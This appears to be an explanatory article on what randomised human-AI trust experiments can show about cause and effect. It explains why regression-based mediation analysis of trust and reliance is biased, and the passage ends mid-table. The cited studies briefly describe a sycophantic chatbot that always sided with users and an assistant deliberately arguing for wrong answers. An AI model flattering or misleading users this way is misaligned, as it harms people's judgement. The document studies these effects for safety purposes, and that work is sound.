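# What human-AI trust experiments can show about cause and effect, and what safety decisions can take from them

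## What a trust experiment randomises and what it measures

In a human-AI trust experiment, people make decisions with advice from an AI system while researchers vary the advice or how it appears. The researchers record how often people follow the advice and usually also ask them how much they trust the system. Many of these studies aim to find ways to stop people from following wrong advice. An oversight intervention is a change to an interface, procedure or training course meant to help people catch and correct an AI system's errors. Common examples are warnings, explanations and a rule that people must commit to their own answer before they see the AI's.

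Researchers often want to explain a result as well as report it, for example by writing that a warning reduced errors because it lowered trust. Whether the data support that explanation depends on which variables the researchers assigned at random and which they only measured.

### The standard experiment

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, ran a typical experiment with 300 people recruited online. Participants imagined that they worked in a university's student support office. They read the records of 15 second-year students, one at a time, and judged whether each would graduate or drop out. With each record they saw a prediction presented as coming from an AI system. The researchers had not used a real model but had fixed the predictions in advance, 11 right and 4 wrong, to make the system about as accurate as people working alone. Participants were not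 told during the task whether their decisions were correct. Afterwards, they answered a questionnaire about their trust in the system.

The experiment randomised whether each participant saw the AI's prediction at once or only after entering a first answer, and whether the prediction came with an explanation. Everyone saw the same 15 students, in shuffled order, with the same four errors.

Most experiments in the field have roughly similar designs. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Of these, 20 collected a decision both before and after the AI's advice, 20 used lay participants, and 7 simulated the AI. Researchers differ more in what they randomise. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) randomised the assistant's accuracy. Some people talked to an assistant that always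 argued for the right answer, and others to one that always argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, the assistant that was always wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time.

The simplest oversight intervention is a warning, shown beside the AI's advice, that the advice may be wrong. A randomly chosen half of the participants see the warning, and the rest see the same advice without it. The experiment measures whether participants accept wrong advice. If the warned group accepts less of it, the natural explanation is that the warning made people trust the system less.

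### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards the AI system, which researchers usually try to measure by questionnaire. Reliance is the observed behaviour of following the AI's advice. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people can rely on a system either less or more than their reported trust would suggest. Some people say they trust a system but do not use it. In one cross-cultural study, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either.

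Studies that measure both reported trust and the rate of agreement with the AI find a modest correlation between them. Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25, which means that trust scores account for about 6% of the variation in agreement. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, reports a correlation of 0.425, or about 18% of the variation.

Much of the advice is right, so relying on it is not bad in itself. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. An experiment needs to count both, because a participant who rejects everything shows no over-reliance but is useless as a check on the system.

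*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured how often people followed both wrong and right advice, in an experiment with 400 people that included a similar warning. Participants answered difficult questions from the American law school admission test, read advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". Bo and colleagues counted only cases where the first answer differed from the advice, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether the advice had influenced the final answer. When the advice was wrong, the control group switched to it in 56% of cases and the disclaimer group in 44%, a difference right at the conventional threshold of significance (p = .05). When the advice was right, the control group followed it in 66% of cases and the disclaimer group in 71%.

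How researchers define reliance can change whether they find an effect. In a second task, people estimated the number of beans in a jar and could move their estimate part of the way towards the AI's figure. With the disclaimer, over-reliance fell significantly, from 32% to 21%, if only near-total adoption of the AI's figure counts as reliance. If any movement towards it counts, the fall was from 85% to 78%, which could be due to chance.

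### Potential outcomes and the total effect

Suppose a participant receives one piece of wrong advice, which may come with a warning. Let Y be 1 if the participant accepts the advice and 0 if not. Y(1) is the value of Y if the participant sees the warning, and Y(0) is the value if the same participant does not. These are the participant's potential outcomes, and the difference between them is the warning's effect on that participant. Nobody can observe both, because the participant either sees the warning or does not. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) cites the statistician Paul Holland's name for this difficulty, the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

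An experiment can still recover an average. The total effect is the average difference in outcome between everyone assigned to the intervention and everyone assigned to the control:

total effect = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

Textbooks such as *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) call this kind of quantity an average treatment effect. Here the treatment is being assigned to the warning, so a participant who never reads it still counts as warned.

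The table uses an invented population of 1,000 people to show why random assignment works. The second-to-last column gives the number of people who get the warning when a coin toss decides, and the last column gives the number when people can switch it on themselves.

| Response to wrong advice | People | Y(1) | Y(0) | Warned by lot | Warned by choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts either way | 300 | 1 | 1 | 150 | 50 |
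| Accepts only without the warning | 300 | 0 | 1 | 150 | 125 |
| Accepts only with the warning | 50 | 1 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Rejects either way | 350 | 0 | 0 | 175 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 350 accept | 600 accept | 500 | 500 |

If everyone saw the warning, 35% would accept the wrong advice, compared with 60% if nobody saw it, so the total effect is a fall of 25 percentage points. When a lot decides who sees the warning, 175 of the 500 warned people accept the advice (35%), as do 300 of the 500 unwarned people (60%). The difference between the groups matches the total effect, even though nobody knows who belongs in which row. When people choose for themselves, careful people who would have rejected the advice anyway tend to switch the warning on. Then 15% of the warned people accept the advice, compared with 85% of the unwarned, and the warning looks almost three times as strong as it is.

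In practice, random assignment does not split every row exactly in half, but the imbalances shrink as the sample grows. Random assignment identifies the total effect in the sense that, with an unlimited sample, the design and its assumptions would determine it. It does not identify how many people are in each row. A population with 350 people who always accept, 250 whom the warning saves, 400 who always reject and nobody whom it harms would produce the same acceptance rates, 35% with the warning and 60% without it.

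In practice, a situation like the one in the last column arises when a person decides who gets the intervention. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a system for tracking trust while people work with an AI. A human operator chose when to prompt participants, so the paper does not attribute the difference between prompted and unprompted steps to the prompts.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets out two assumptions that are implicit in the notation. The first is that one person's outcome doesn't depend on whether other people saw the warning, which could fail in an office where colleagues talk. The second is that the treatment has only one version. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" and "Remember to verify this information" are both warnings, but they may have different effects, so a total effect is specific to the wording, the task and the people in the experiment.

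### Variables measured after assignment

Random assignment balances the two groups on whatever was already settled beforehand, such as expertise or past experience with chatbots. It does not guarantee balance on a post-treatment variable, which is anything measured after assignment that the assignment may have changed. Examples are the trust score and the answer to a manipulation check, a question asked after the treatment to see whether participants noticed, understood or believed it. In the warning experiment, this question might be "Did the screen say that the AI can be wrong?"

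Whether a treatment could have affected a variable depends on when the variable was measured. Jones and colleagues excluded 14 of the 140 people in their first experiment for failing attention checks, but everyone answered those checks before receiving any advice, so the advice could not have influenced who failed. The law-test study is less clear-cut because participants' first answers to each question determine which cases enter the analysis, and only the first answer to the opening question came before any disclaimer. By the next question, a participant had already read one and might have been thinking harder as a result, so some of the selection happens after treatment. The distortion is probably small, but random assignment does not rule it out.

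### Three claims about one warning

"The warning worked by lowering trust" combines a claim about effect (the warning reduces over-reliance) with a claim about mechanism (it does so by lowering trust). Readers who want to design a better intervention tend to assume as well that other ways of lowering trust would reduce over-reliance. Randomly assigning the warning supports only the claim about effect.

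Even a claim about the randomised treatment's effect needs enough data and a suitable outcome measure. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) randomly assigned 186 medical students to see that warning or not. The students diagnosed three cases and then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that disagreed with them. They changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% with it. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, so the outcome measures reliance, not over-reliance.

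The mechanism claim makes trust a mediator, a variable that the intervention changes and that in turn changes the outcome. The part of the total effect that passes through trust is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect. Because the experiment randomises who sees the warning, it identifies the warning's effects on both trust and acceptance. It leaves open whether trust changes acceptance, because it does not randomise how much each participant trusts the system.

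Suppose the warning makes people reread the case, and rereading exposes the AI's error. Suppose the warning also separately lowers their opinion of the system, and that some people in both groups are sceptical of technology in general, so they report low trust and reject more advice. The data will then show that the warning lowered both trust and acceptance, and that people with less trust accepted less advice. We would expect the same results if the warning reduced acceptance by lowering trust, but in this example trust has no effect on acceptance. General scepticism is a confounder here, a variable that influences two others and so makes them move together without one causing the other. *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) defines the term more strictly, as a variable that is fixed before the supposed cause and belongs to a set where adjusting for every variable removes the bias but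 adjusting for only some of them does not.

In the experiment on student records, participants answered the trust questionnaire after all 15 decisions, so how often a participant agreed with the AI could have affected their trust score as easily as the reverse.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that explanations raised trust through perceived understanding, but notes that this indirect effect does not by itself establish a causal mechanism, because the study only measured understanding. Kıyak and colleagues claim more than their design can show. They explain their result by the students' low opinion of ChatGPT's credibility, which a warning could hardly lower. That may be right, but the diagnosis rates would be the same if the students had ignored the warning. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found the same problem across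 the literature they reviewed, where researchers aim an intervention at people's scepticism or checking, measure reliance, and infer the steps in between.

Trust and influence can also respond differently to the same label. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot may agree with users even when they are wrong lowered both kinds of trust that the researchers measured, by 0.18 and 0.11 standard deviations. It did not reliably change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. The drop in trust was so small that even a strong link between trust and these outcomes would have changed them very little, so the result doesn't rule out that trust plays a part in the chatbot's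 influence. The confidence interval for people's belief that they were right also includes a reduction of 0.19 standard deviations, which is larger than the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

The student records showed the opposite pattern. Having to answer first multiplied the odds of accepting wrong advice by about 1.6 but had no overall effect on reported trust.

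The transfer claim needs still more evidence, because there are different ways to lower trust and their effects may differ. *A First Course in Causal Inference* illustrates this problem with body weight. Diet, exercise and surgery can all reduce it by the same amount but have quite different effects on how long a person lives. In the law-test study, Bo and colleagues tested both the disclaimer and red highlighting on words about which the model was uncertain. With either intervention, participants rated the advice as less helpful and resisted wrong advice more often than the control group did. But they followed right advice in 71% of cases with the disclaimer and 52% with the highlighting. Neither figure differs significantly from the control group's 66%, so this is only a hint that the two interventions have different effects. Researchers could follow it up, because they can randomly assign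 highlighting as easily as a warning.

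## How regression-based mediation works and why it is biased

Researchers often test a claim such as "the warning worked by lowering trust" without running another experiment. They fit regressions to their existing data to estimate how much of the warning's effect on reliance passes through trust. The usual method comes from a 1986 paper by the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny, which had nearly 125,000 citations by 2024, as Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024) report in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*. According to *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* (2021), leading journals of social or personality psychology rarely publish an issue without such an analysis.

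### The three equations

Let X be 1 for a participant who sees the warning and 0 for one who does not. Let M be the participant's trust score and Y a score for how much the participant relies on wrong advice. The method fits three regressions:

M = i₁ + aX + e₁

Y = i₂ + cX + e₂

Y = i₃ + c′X + bM + e₃

The i terms are constants, and the e terms stand for everything else that makes one participant's score differ from another's. In the first equation, a is the warning's effect on trust. In the second, c is its total effect on reliance. In the third, which includes both the warning and trust, b is the difference in reliance between two people in the same condition whose trust differs by one point, and c′ is the difference in reliance between a warned and an unwarned person with the same trust score.

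The product ab estimates the indirect effect, and c′ estimates the direct effect. If the warning lowers trust by half a point, and each point of trust is associated with 0.2 points more reliance, then ab is −0.1. When the regressions are linear and use the same participants, the two estimates add up to the total effect, c = c′ + ab. The indirect effect therefore also equals the warning's coefficient without trust in the regression minus its coefficient with trust included.

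Baron and Kenny's original procedure required evidence of a total effect, then of an effect on the mediator, then of a link between the mediator and the outcome in the third equation. Schuler and colleagues note that methodologists have since dropped the first requirement, because two pathways can cancel each other out and leave no total effect.

### What the software adds

Many researchers run the analysis with PROCESS, an add-on for the statistics programs SPSS, SAS and R. Its developer, Hayes (2025), explains in *Counterfactual/Potential Outcomes "Causal Mediation Analysis" with Treatment by Mediator Interaction Using PROCESS* that by default it fits the first and third equations by ordinary least squares and reports ab and c′. Users can add several mediators side by side, or covariates, which are other measured variables that might influence both trust and reliance.

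Since 2022, users have also been able to let the link between trust and reliance differ between the two conditions. This adds the product of X and M to the third equation, with coefficient d, and changes the indirect effect from ab to a(b + d). The default equations assume that d is zero, which would be wrong if, for example, warned people act on their distrust and unwarned people do not.

Structural equation models fit all the equations together. Researchers can use them to treat trust as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that several questionnaire items each measure imperfectly, and to check how closely the model reproduces the data. When there are three variables, each measured by a single score, these models give the same a, b and c′ as separate regressions.

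All these versions are biased because they estimate b by comparing people whose trust differed for reasons the researchers did not control.

### Where the bias comes from

Random assignment protects the estimates of a and c from bias, but not the estimates from the third equation, even though all of them come from the same experiment.

To see why it doesn't, read the third equation as a true description of what causes reliance, so that b and c′ are the real effects and e₃ contains all the other causes. A regression with two predictors finds the coefficient on M by first removing whatever X predicts about M. What remains of M is e₁, the part of a person's trust that the warning does not explain. Substituting the first equation into the third gives

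Y = constant + (c′ + ab)X + be₁ + e₃

The estimate of b is the slope of Y on e₁, which is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of e₁. Since X is unrelated to e₁, only the last two terms matter, and as the sample grows

estimate of b → b + cov(e₁, e₃) / var(e₁)

The regression still gets a and the total effect right. Since the direct effect is what remains of the total after subtracting ab, it must absorb the error with the opposite sign:

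estimate of c′ → c′ − a × cov(e₁, e₃) / var(e₁)

John Bullock, Donald Green and Shang Ha set out this bias in 2010. The extra term contains only e₁ and e₃, the other causes of trust and of reliance. Assigning the warning by coin toss makes it unrelated to both but doesn't change how they relate to each other. If anything other than the warning moves trust and reliance together, a larger sample will not remove the bias. Reading ab as a causal effect therefore requires assuming sequential ignorability, which means that the treatment is as good as random and that, given the treatment and measured background, the mediator is too.

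### An effect that looks 83% mediated

Suppose a warning lowers trust by 0.5 points and reliance by 0.3 points, and trust has no effect on reliance. People differ in their general disposition towards technology, which has a variance of 1. A person one point more favourable to technology scores one point higher on both trust and reliance. Each score also contains unrelated noise with a variance of 1.

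The other causes of trust, e₁, are disposition plus noise, so their variance is 2. They share only disposition with the other causes of reliance, so the covariance is 1. The estimate of b tends to 0 + 1/2 = 0.5, and everything else follows:

| Quantity | True value | Regression estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Warning's effect on trust (a) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Effect of trust on reliance (b) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Indirect effect (ab) | 0 | −0.25 |
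| Direct effect (c′) | −0.3 | −0.05 |
| Total effect (c) | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Share of the total effect that appears mediated | 0% | 83% |

In this population, lowering trust would not reduce reliance. A researcher who saw the right-hand column would still conclude that the warning works almost entirely by lowering trust, and might recommend other ways of lowering it.

The estimate of b is wrong because people who like technology score high on both trust and reliance. The direct effect is also wrong, even though the researchers randomised the warning. If a warned and an unwarned person report the same trust, the warned person must have started half a point higher, because the warning lowered their score by that much. Half of the variation in starting trust comes from disposition, so the warned person is on average 0.25 points more favourable to technology. That adds 0.25 to their reliance, while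 the warning takes away 0.3, leaving a difference of −0.05, which is the regression's direct effect. Comparing people with equal trust therefore matches warned people with unwarned people of a different disposition, which undoes the random assignment.

Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, explains the same reversal with an imaginary calculus course. A lottery decides which class has weekly quizzes, and the quizzes make students study more. Students who love mathematics also study more, and do other things that improve their grades. Alexa's class has quizzes and Siri's does not, so with no other information we would expect Alexa to do better in the exam. But if both studied for 28 hours, we should expect Siri to do better, because she studied that much without quizzes and so probably likes mathematics more.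 Among students who study for the same amount of time, having had quizzes predicts a worse grade, even though quizzes improve grades.

Simonsohn also simulated data in which the mediator carried none of the effect, and the regression attributed 100% of it to the mediator. The warning example gives the same result if trust falls by 0.6 points instead of 0.5. Simonsohn points out that Kenny and Charles Judd had already described this bias in 1981, and that the famous 1986 paper does not mention it.

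The same arithmetic can make mediation appear when the intervention has no effect on the outcome. Suppose that the warning still lowers trust by half a point but leaves reliance unchanged. With the same disposition influencing both trust and reliance, the regression gives an indirect effect of −0.25 and a direct effect of +0.25. The warning then appears to reduce reliance by lowering trust and to increase it equally in some other way, though it does neither. Researchers who required a total effect before testing for mediation would not have run this regression. This error could occur with a result like that of Ibrahim and colleagues, whose warning about sycophantic chatbots lowered trust without reliably changing people's judgements.

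### How large the bias is likely to be

Simonsohn concludes that researchers should generally expect mediation analysis to be invalid. Anyone who runs it expects trust and reliance to move together when the warning changes trust, so they should expect other influences to move them together too. This is a good reason to expect some bias, but it does not show that the bias is large. The bias in the indirect effect is the warning's effect on trust multiplied by the non-causal part of the link between trust and reliance, and either can be small.

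In the student-records experiment, the correlation between trust and agreement was 0.25. If it was the same within each condition and none of it was causal, a warning that lowered trust by half a standard deviation would still appear to reduce agreement by 0.125 standard deviations through trust. If the warning lowered trust by only 0.18 standard deviations, the larger of the two falls that Ibrahim and colleagues measured, the false indirect effect would be 0.045 standard deviations. That might be trivial next to a large total effect, but many warnings have small total effects, and it could account for most of a small one.

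The bias can also hide real mediation, so a null result from this analysis is no more reliable than a positive one. People who know a lot about AI might trust a good system more than others but rely on it less because they catch more of its errors. That would make the covariance between the other causes of trust and the other causes of reliance negative. If each point of trust adds 0.5 to reliance and the extra term in the formula is −0.5, the estimate of b is zero, and trust appears to carry none of the effect even if it carries all of it.

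### Rival mediators

People bring their disposition to the experiment, but the warning itself can also create a link between trust and reliance by changing a second mediator that the researchers did not measure. Suppose the warning makes people check the advice more, raising checking by 0.5 points on a scale where it has a variance of 1 within each condition. Each point of checking lowers trust by one point, because people find mistakes, and lowers reliance by 0.6. Trust again has no effect on reliance and includes noise with a variance of 1. The warning therefore lowers trust by 0.5 and reliance by 0.3, as before. The regression now attributes half of the effect on reliance to trust, although all of it comes from checking.

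A rival mediator does not bias the estimate if it is unrelated to trust among people in the same condition. But it is hard to believe that checking is unrelated to trust in this way, and Simonsohn thinks this bias affects virtually every published mediation analysis.

The differences in checking arise during the experiment, so measuring people's background beforehand would not solve the problem. The researchers would have to record checking, perhaps from the time people spend on each case, and add it to the equations. Schuler and colleagues call such a variable a post-treatment confounder. Checking distorts the link between trust and reliance, but it is also one of the ways the warning affects reliance. The analyst therefore has to decide whether an effect that runs from the warning through checking, then trust, to reliance should count as mediation by trust.

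### Errors in the trust score

A questionnaire measures trust imperfectly. Suppose that this time the warning affects reliance only through trust and that there is no confounding. The warning lowers trust by 0.5, each point of trust adds 0.5 to reliance, and the total effect is −0.25. Within each condition, true trust has a variance of 1, and the questionnaire adds random error with a variance of 0.5. True trust then accounts for two-thirds of the variance in the scores, so the regression estimate of b is two-thirds of its true value, or 0.33. The estimated indirect effect is −0.17, which is 67% of the total effect, even though trust mediates all of it.

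Hayes and co-authors conclude that many published mediation analyses must contain some bias of this kind, perhaps a lot. They recommend errors-in-variables regression, which corrects the estimates if the researcher has a reasonable figure for the questionnaire's reliability. Reliability is the share of variation in the scores that is not measurement error. PROCESS has offered this correction since version 5.

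Correcting for questionnaire error helps only with that problem and can make the overall answer worse. In the example with the 83%, adding questionnaire error with a variance of 1 to the trust scores weakens the false link between trust and reliance, so the share that appears mediated falls to 56%. Correcting for the error with exactly the right reliability brings the share back to 83%. The corrected estimate measures the association between trust and reliance more accurately, but none of that association comes from trust causing reliance.

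Measurement error in the covariates can also leave bias. Researchers who suspect that disposition is a confounder can measure it before the experiment and add it to the equations. In the example, a perfect measure would remove the bias, but with a measure whose reliability is 0.8, which many researchers would consider good, 28% of the effect would still appear to be mediated.

*The trouble with triples* (2023), a paper on mediation analysis in genetics, shows more generally that with measurement error, data from any causal structure among three variables can look like partial mediation, and that the false finding becomes more likely as the sample grows. The problem is smaller when an experimenter assigns a warning, because there is no error in the record of who was assigned to it. If trust and reliance have nothing in common except the warning, random error in the trust score cannot create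 an indirect effect. But error that affects both the trust and reliance scores can create one. When both scores come from the same questionnaire, for example, people who tick high numbers whatever the question will seem to trust more and rely more. Measuring reliance by counting actual decisions avoids this particular problem.

### When reliance changes trust

The third equation assumes that trust influences reliance and not the reverse. In many experiments, including the one on student records, participants answer the trust questionnaire after making their decisions, so the order of measurement does not support this assumption.

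Suppose that participants base their trust score partly on how they have just behaved, so that each point of reliance adds one point to reported trust. The warning lowers reliance by 0.3 through some other route, so trust also falls by 0.3. If reliance has a variance of 1 within each condition and trust contains further noise with a variance of 1, the regression attributes half of the warning's effect on reliance to trust, even though trust in this example has no effect on reliance.

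Measuring trust before a decision ensures that the decision cannot affect the measurement. Confounding is still possible, because a favourable disposition towards technology can raise both trust at the start and reliance ten minutes later. In experiments with many rounds, trust before the fifth decision may also depend on what happened in the first four.

### What bootstrapping can and cannot fix

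Papers often support an indirect effect with a bootstrap confidence interval. The software resamples the participants with replacement thousands of times, recalculates ab each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This is a sensible way to account for chance, because the product of two estimates does not follow a bell curve in small samples.

But every new sample contains the same confounding. In the example where the true indirect effect is zero, a typical interval with 400 participants would run from about −0.40 to −0.11. With 4,000 participants it would run from −0.30 to −0.20, and with 40,000 from −0.26 to −0.24. As the study gets larger, the interval narrows around −0.25, and researchers become more confident in the wrong answer.

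Checking the residuals does not reveal confounding either. Least squares chooses b so that the residuals are uncorrelated with trust, even when the true other causes of reliance are correlated with it. The *PROCESS Documentation Addendum* (Hayes, 2025) explains that recent versions of the software report unusual cases, uneven spread and other signs of trouble in each regression, but confounding does not produce these signs.

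### Why good fit is no evidence

Users of structural equation models often report that their model fits the data well. With three variables, the data supply three variances and three covariances. The mediation model estimates six quantities from them: a, b, c′, the variance of X and the variances of the two error terms. It therefore always reproduces the variances and covariances exactly, and would fit just as well if trust had no effect.

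Larger models can fail to fit the data, so researchers can at least reject some of them. Lüken, Rohrer and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Inference in JASP*, describe a module for the free statistics program JASP that makes the causal assumptions of such models more explicit and lets users test them. If a model has no arrow between two variables, it implies that they are unrelated once certain other variables are held constant, and users can check this against their data. The simple mediation model has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it can't be tested this way.

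### Why reversing the arrows does not settle the direction

Some researchers, often at a reviewer's request, swap the mediator and the outcome and run the analysis again. If the indirect effect is larger in the original order, they take this as support for their model. *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class* (Cintron and Thoemmes, 2026) shows that this comparison can favor the wrong model. In its example, the true model is known, and X has a direct effect of 0.70 on Y and an indirect effect through M of only 0.04. Reversing the arrow between M and Y raises the indirect effect to 0.65, even though the two models fit the data identically.

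The check also fails in the disposition example. The indirect effect is −0.25 with trust as the mediator, and −0.15 with reliance as the mediator and trust as the outcome. The larger magnitude of the first effect suggests that trust is the mediator, but neither variable influences the other.

Cintron and Thoemmes also counted the causal diagrams that fit the data equally well. For three variables that are all connected, there are 109 such diagrams if hidden common causes are possible. Randomising X leaves five. In the warning example, either trust changes reliance, reliance changes trust, something else influences both, or a common cause is combined with an effect in one direction or the other. These five diagrams differ only in how trust and reliance are related, which is the relationship the mechanism claim depends on.

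Cintron and Thoemmes apply this to a published experiment in which participants read about violent or nonviolent protests, rated how constructively disruptive the protest was, and said whether they would support concessions. The original paper reported that perceived disruption mediated the effect of protest type on support. Cintron and Thoemmes are willing to assume that the perception came before the support, since that is more plausible than the reverse. Even then, a hidden common cause could account for some or all of the link between the two, and they consider it implausible that no such cause existed.

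*Response to Thoemmes and Lemmer (2019) regarding mediation analysis* accepts that researchers should not reverse the arrows simply to see which model looks better, but defends doing so as a check for artificial mediation when an experiment measured the mediator after the outcome. It supports this with a simulation. The example where reliance changed trust also gives the check some support. The reversed analysis correctly shows that reliance carries the whole effect on trust, while the original order shows only half of the effect as mediated. A result like that should make a researcher doubt the original order, but a suitable mix of hidden causes could produce the same correlations, so the check cannot settle the direction.

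### How often researchers deal with the assumptions

Published reviews of how researchers use mediation analysis mostly cover fields other than human-AI interaction. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis* describes decades of criticism from statisticians that researchers have largely ignored. *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* (2022) found that 32 of 50 studies using mediation analysis measured the mediator and the outcome at the same time. Establishing the order of events matters even more in these studies than in experiments, because they did not randomise anything.

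*Using Mediation Analysis to Understand How Treatments for Paediatric Pain Work* (2021) is a closer comparison, because nearly all of its data came from randomised trials. It examined 53 mediation models from six studies. All 53 used a mediator measured before the outcome, and 44 came with further analyses to support that order. But only 21 adjusted for any variable that might influence both the mediator and the outcome, and only two allowed for interactions. With so few studies, these counts may reflect the habits of a few research teams, but they suggest that researchers pay more attention to timing than to confounding, which can bias the result even when the timing is right.

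## What would have to be true for a mediated effect to be causal

Defenders of mediation analysis accept that the regressions give a biased answer when something else affects both trust and reliance. They reply that researchers should state their assumptions, adjust for the confounders they can measure, and work out how badly the assumptions would have to fail before the conclusion changed. Kenny answers critics that a mediation model has always been a causal model, so its estimates are worth little if the researcher has the causes wrong. On this view, the fault lies with people who run the regressions without defending the model. This view is fair to the method, but the 1986 paper did not warn those people about the bias.

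Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, argue that the study of mechanisms is "too important to abandon". They point out that most research depends on some untestable assumption. Their work belongs to a literature on causal mediation in which researchers define the indirect effect and work out what would identify it before choosing a statistical model.

### An outcome that nobody observes

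Let M(1) be the trust that a participant would have after seeing the warning, and M(0) the trust that the same participant would have without it. Let Y(x, m) be 1 if the participant would accept a piece of wrong advice in condition x with trust m, and 0 if not. The indirect effect for that participant is

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

Suppose someone would rate their trust in the system 6 out of 7 without the warning and 4 with it. The first term is what this person does after seeing the warning, with trust at 4. The second is what they would do if they saw the warning but their trust stayed at 6. Only trust differs between the two terms, so any difference in behaviour must be due to trust.

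We observe Y(1, M(1)) in warned participants and Y(0, M(0)) in unwarned participants. We don't observe Y(1, M(0)) in either group, because it is the outcome for a person who sees the warning but has the trust they would have had without it. The only exceptions are warned participants whose trust the warning didn't change, and we can't tell who they are. The total effect also involves an outcome that is missing for each person, but we observe that outcome in the other group.

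The direct effect, Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)), contains the same unobserved term. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, so an experiment can identify their sum without identifying either one.

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) report in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* that statisticians disagree about whether to estimate such a quantity at all. Donald Rubin is uncomfortable with inferences about outcomes that can never occur, while Judea Pearl considers them important for policy. Trust raises a further concern, because the notation Y(1, 4) assumes that a trust score of 4 has the same consequences however the person arrived at it. Someone who distrusts a system because of a banner may behave differently from someone who distrusts it after catching it in a mistake.

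### Sequential ignorability

Let X again be the condition and let C be everything the researchers measured about participants beforehand. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given". Sequential ignorability has two parts:

{Y(x′, m), M(x)} ⊥ X | C

Y(x′, m) ⊥ M(x) | X = x, C

Both lines must hold for every level of trust m, whether x and x′ are the same condition or different ones. The first requires the warning to be assigned as if at random, which a coin toss guarantees. The second requires the same of trust among people in the same condition with the same background. Their actual trust must be unrelated to how they would behave at any given level of trust. Every level of trust must also be possible in both conditions for people of each background, because otherwise there is nobody to compare.

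Imai and colleagues proved that, if all this holds, the data identify the average indirect effect even when the relationships are not linear. Suppose trust is either high or low, and 70% of unwarned people and 40% of warned people have high trust. Among the warned, 50% of those with high trust accept wrong advice, as do 30% of those with low trust, so 38% accept it overall. If warned people had the trust levels of the unwarned group, an estimated 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 30% = 44% would accept it. The indirect effect of the warning is therefore a fall of 6 percentage points. This calculation assumes that warned people with low trust would accept wrong advice at the 50% rate if their trust were high, which sequential ignorability allows.

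The same approach corrects a common mistake with yes-or-no outcomes such as accepting advice. Researchers often fit a logistic or probit regression and multiply the coefficients as before, but the product is not a difference in probability. Imai and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which a negative news story about a Hispanic immigrant made people anxious and more opposed to immigration. The product of coefficients was 0.347, although the story raised the probability of wanting less immigration by only 0.195 in total. When they predicted each person's outcome at the two levels of anxiety and took the difference, the indirect effect was 0.105, or 54% of the total.

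The second part of the assumption is very hard to meet in a trust study. Before the warning appears, researchers would have to measure, with little error, everything that influences both trust and reliance, such as disposition towards technology, expertise and confidence in one's own judgement. They would also have to measure trust before the decisions it is supposed to explain.

Even this is not enough if the warning changes one of the confounders, as it does when it makes people check the advice. Even if the researchers measured checking perfectly and included it, the indirect effect through trust would still not be identified. To work out Y(1, M(0)), they would need to combine the checking a person does when warned with the trust that same person would have after the checking they do when not warned. Because the two amounts of checking belong to different conditions, no data show how they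 are related within one person.

An extra assumption can fill the gap, such as that the warning's direct effect on each person is the same at every level of trust. Imai and colleagues note that other methodologists have called this assumption "very restrictive and unrealistic". *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) more cautiously derives the range of effects that the data allow instead of a single estimate.

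Researchers can also estimate "interventional" effects, described in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues, 2022). The indirect version compares what would happen if each warned person had a trust level drawn at random from similar unwarned people with what would happen if it were drawn from similar warned people. Interventional effects require weaker assumptions than effects that use each person's own M(0), and may be closer to what a designer wants to know. But the direct and indirect versions may not add up to the total effect, and researchers must still measure whatever confounds trust and reliance.

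### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Nobody can be sure of having measured every confounder, so the defence relies heavily on sensitivity analysis. The usual measure is ρ (rho), the correlation between e₁ and e₃, which are the other causes of trust and the other causes of reliance in the regression equations. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero. The analyst assumes other values in turn and recalculates the indirect effect each time. Let r be the correlation between trust and reliance among people in the same condition, and let s_M and s_Y be the standard deviations of trust and reliance within a condition. With a randomised treatment and linear equations, Imai and colleagues showed that

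indirect effect = a × (s_Y / s_M) × [r − ρ√((1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²))]

In the example where 83% of the effect appeared to be mediated, a is −0.5, r is 0.5 and the two standard deviations are equal. The total effect is −0.3 whatever ρ is.

| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
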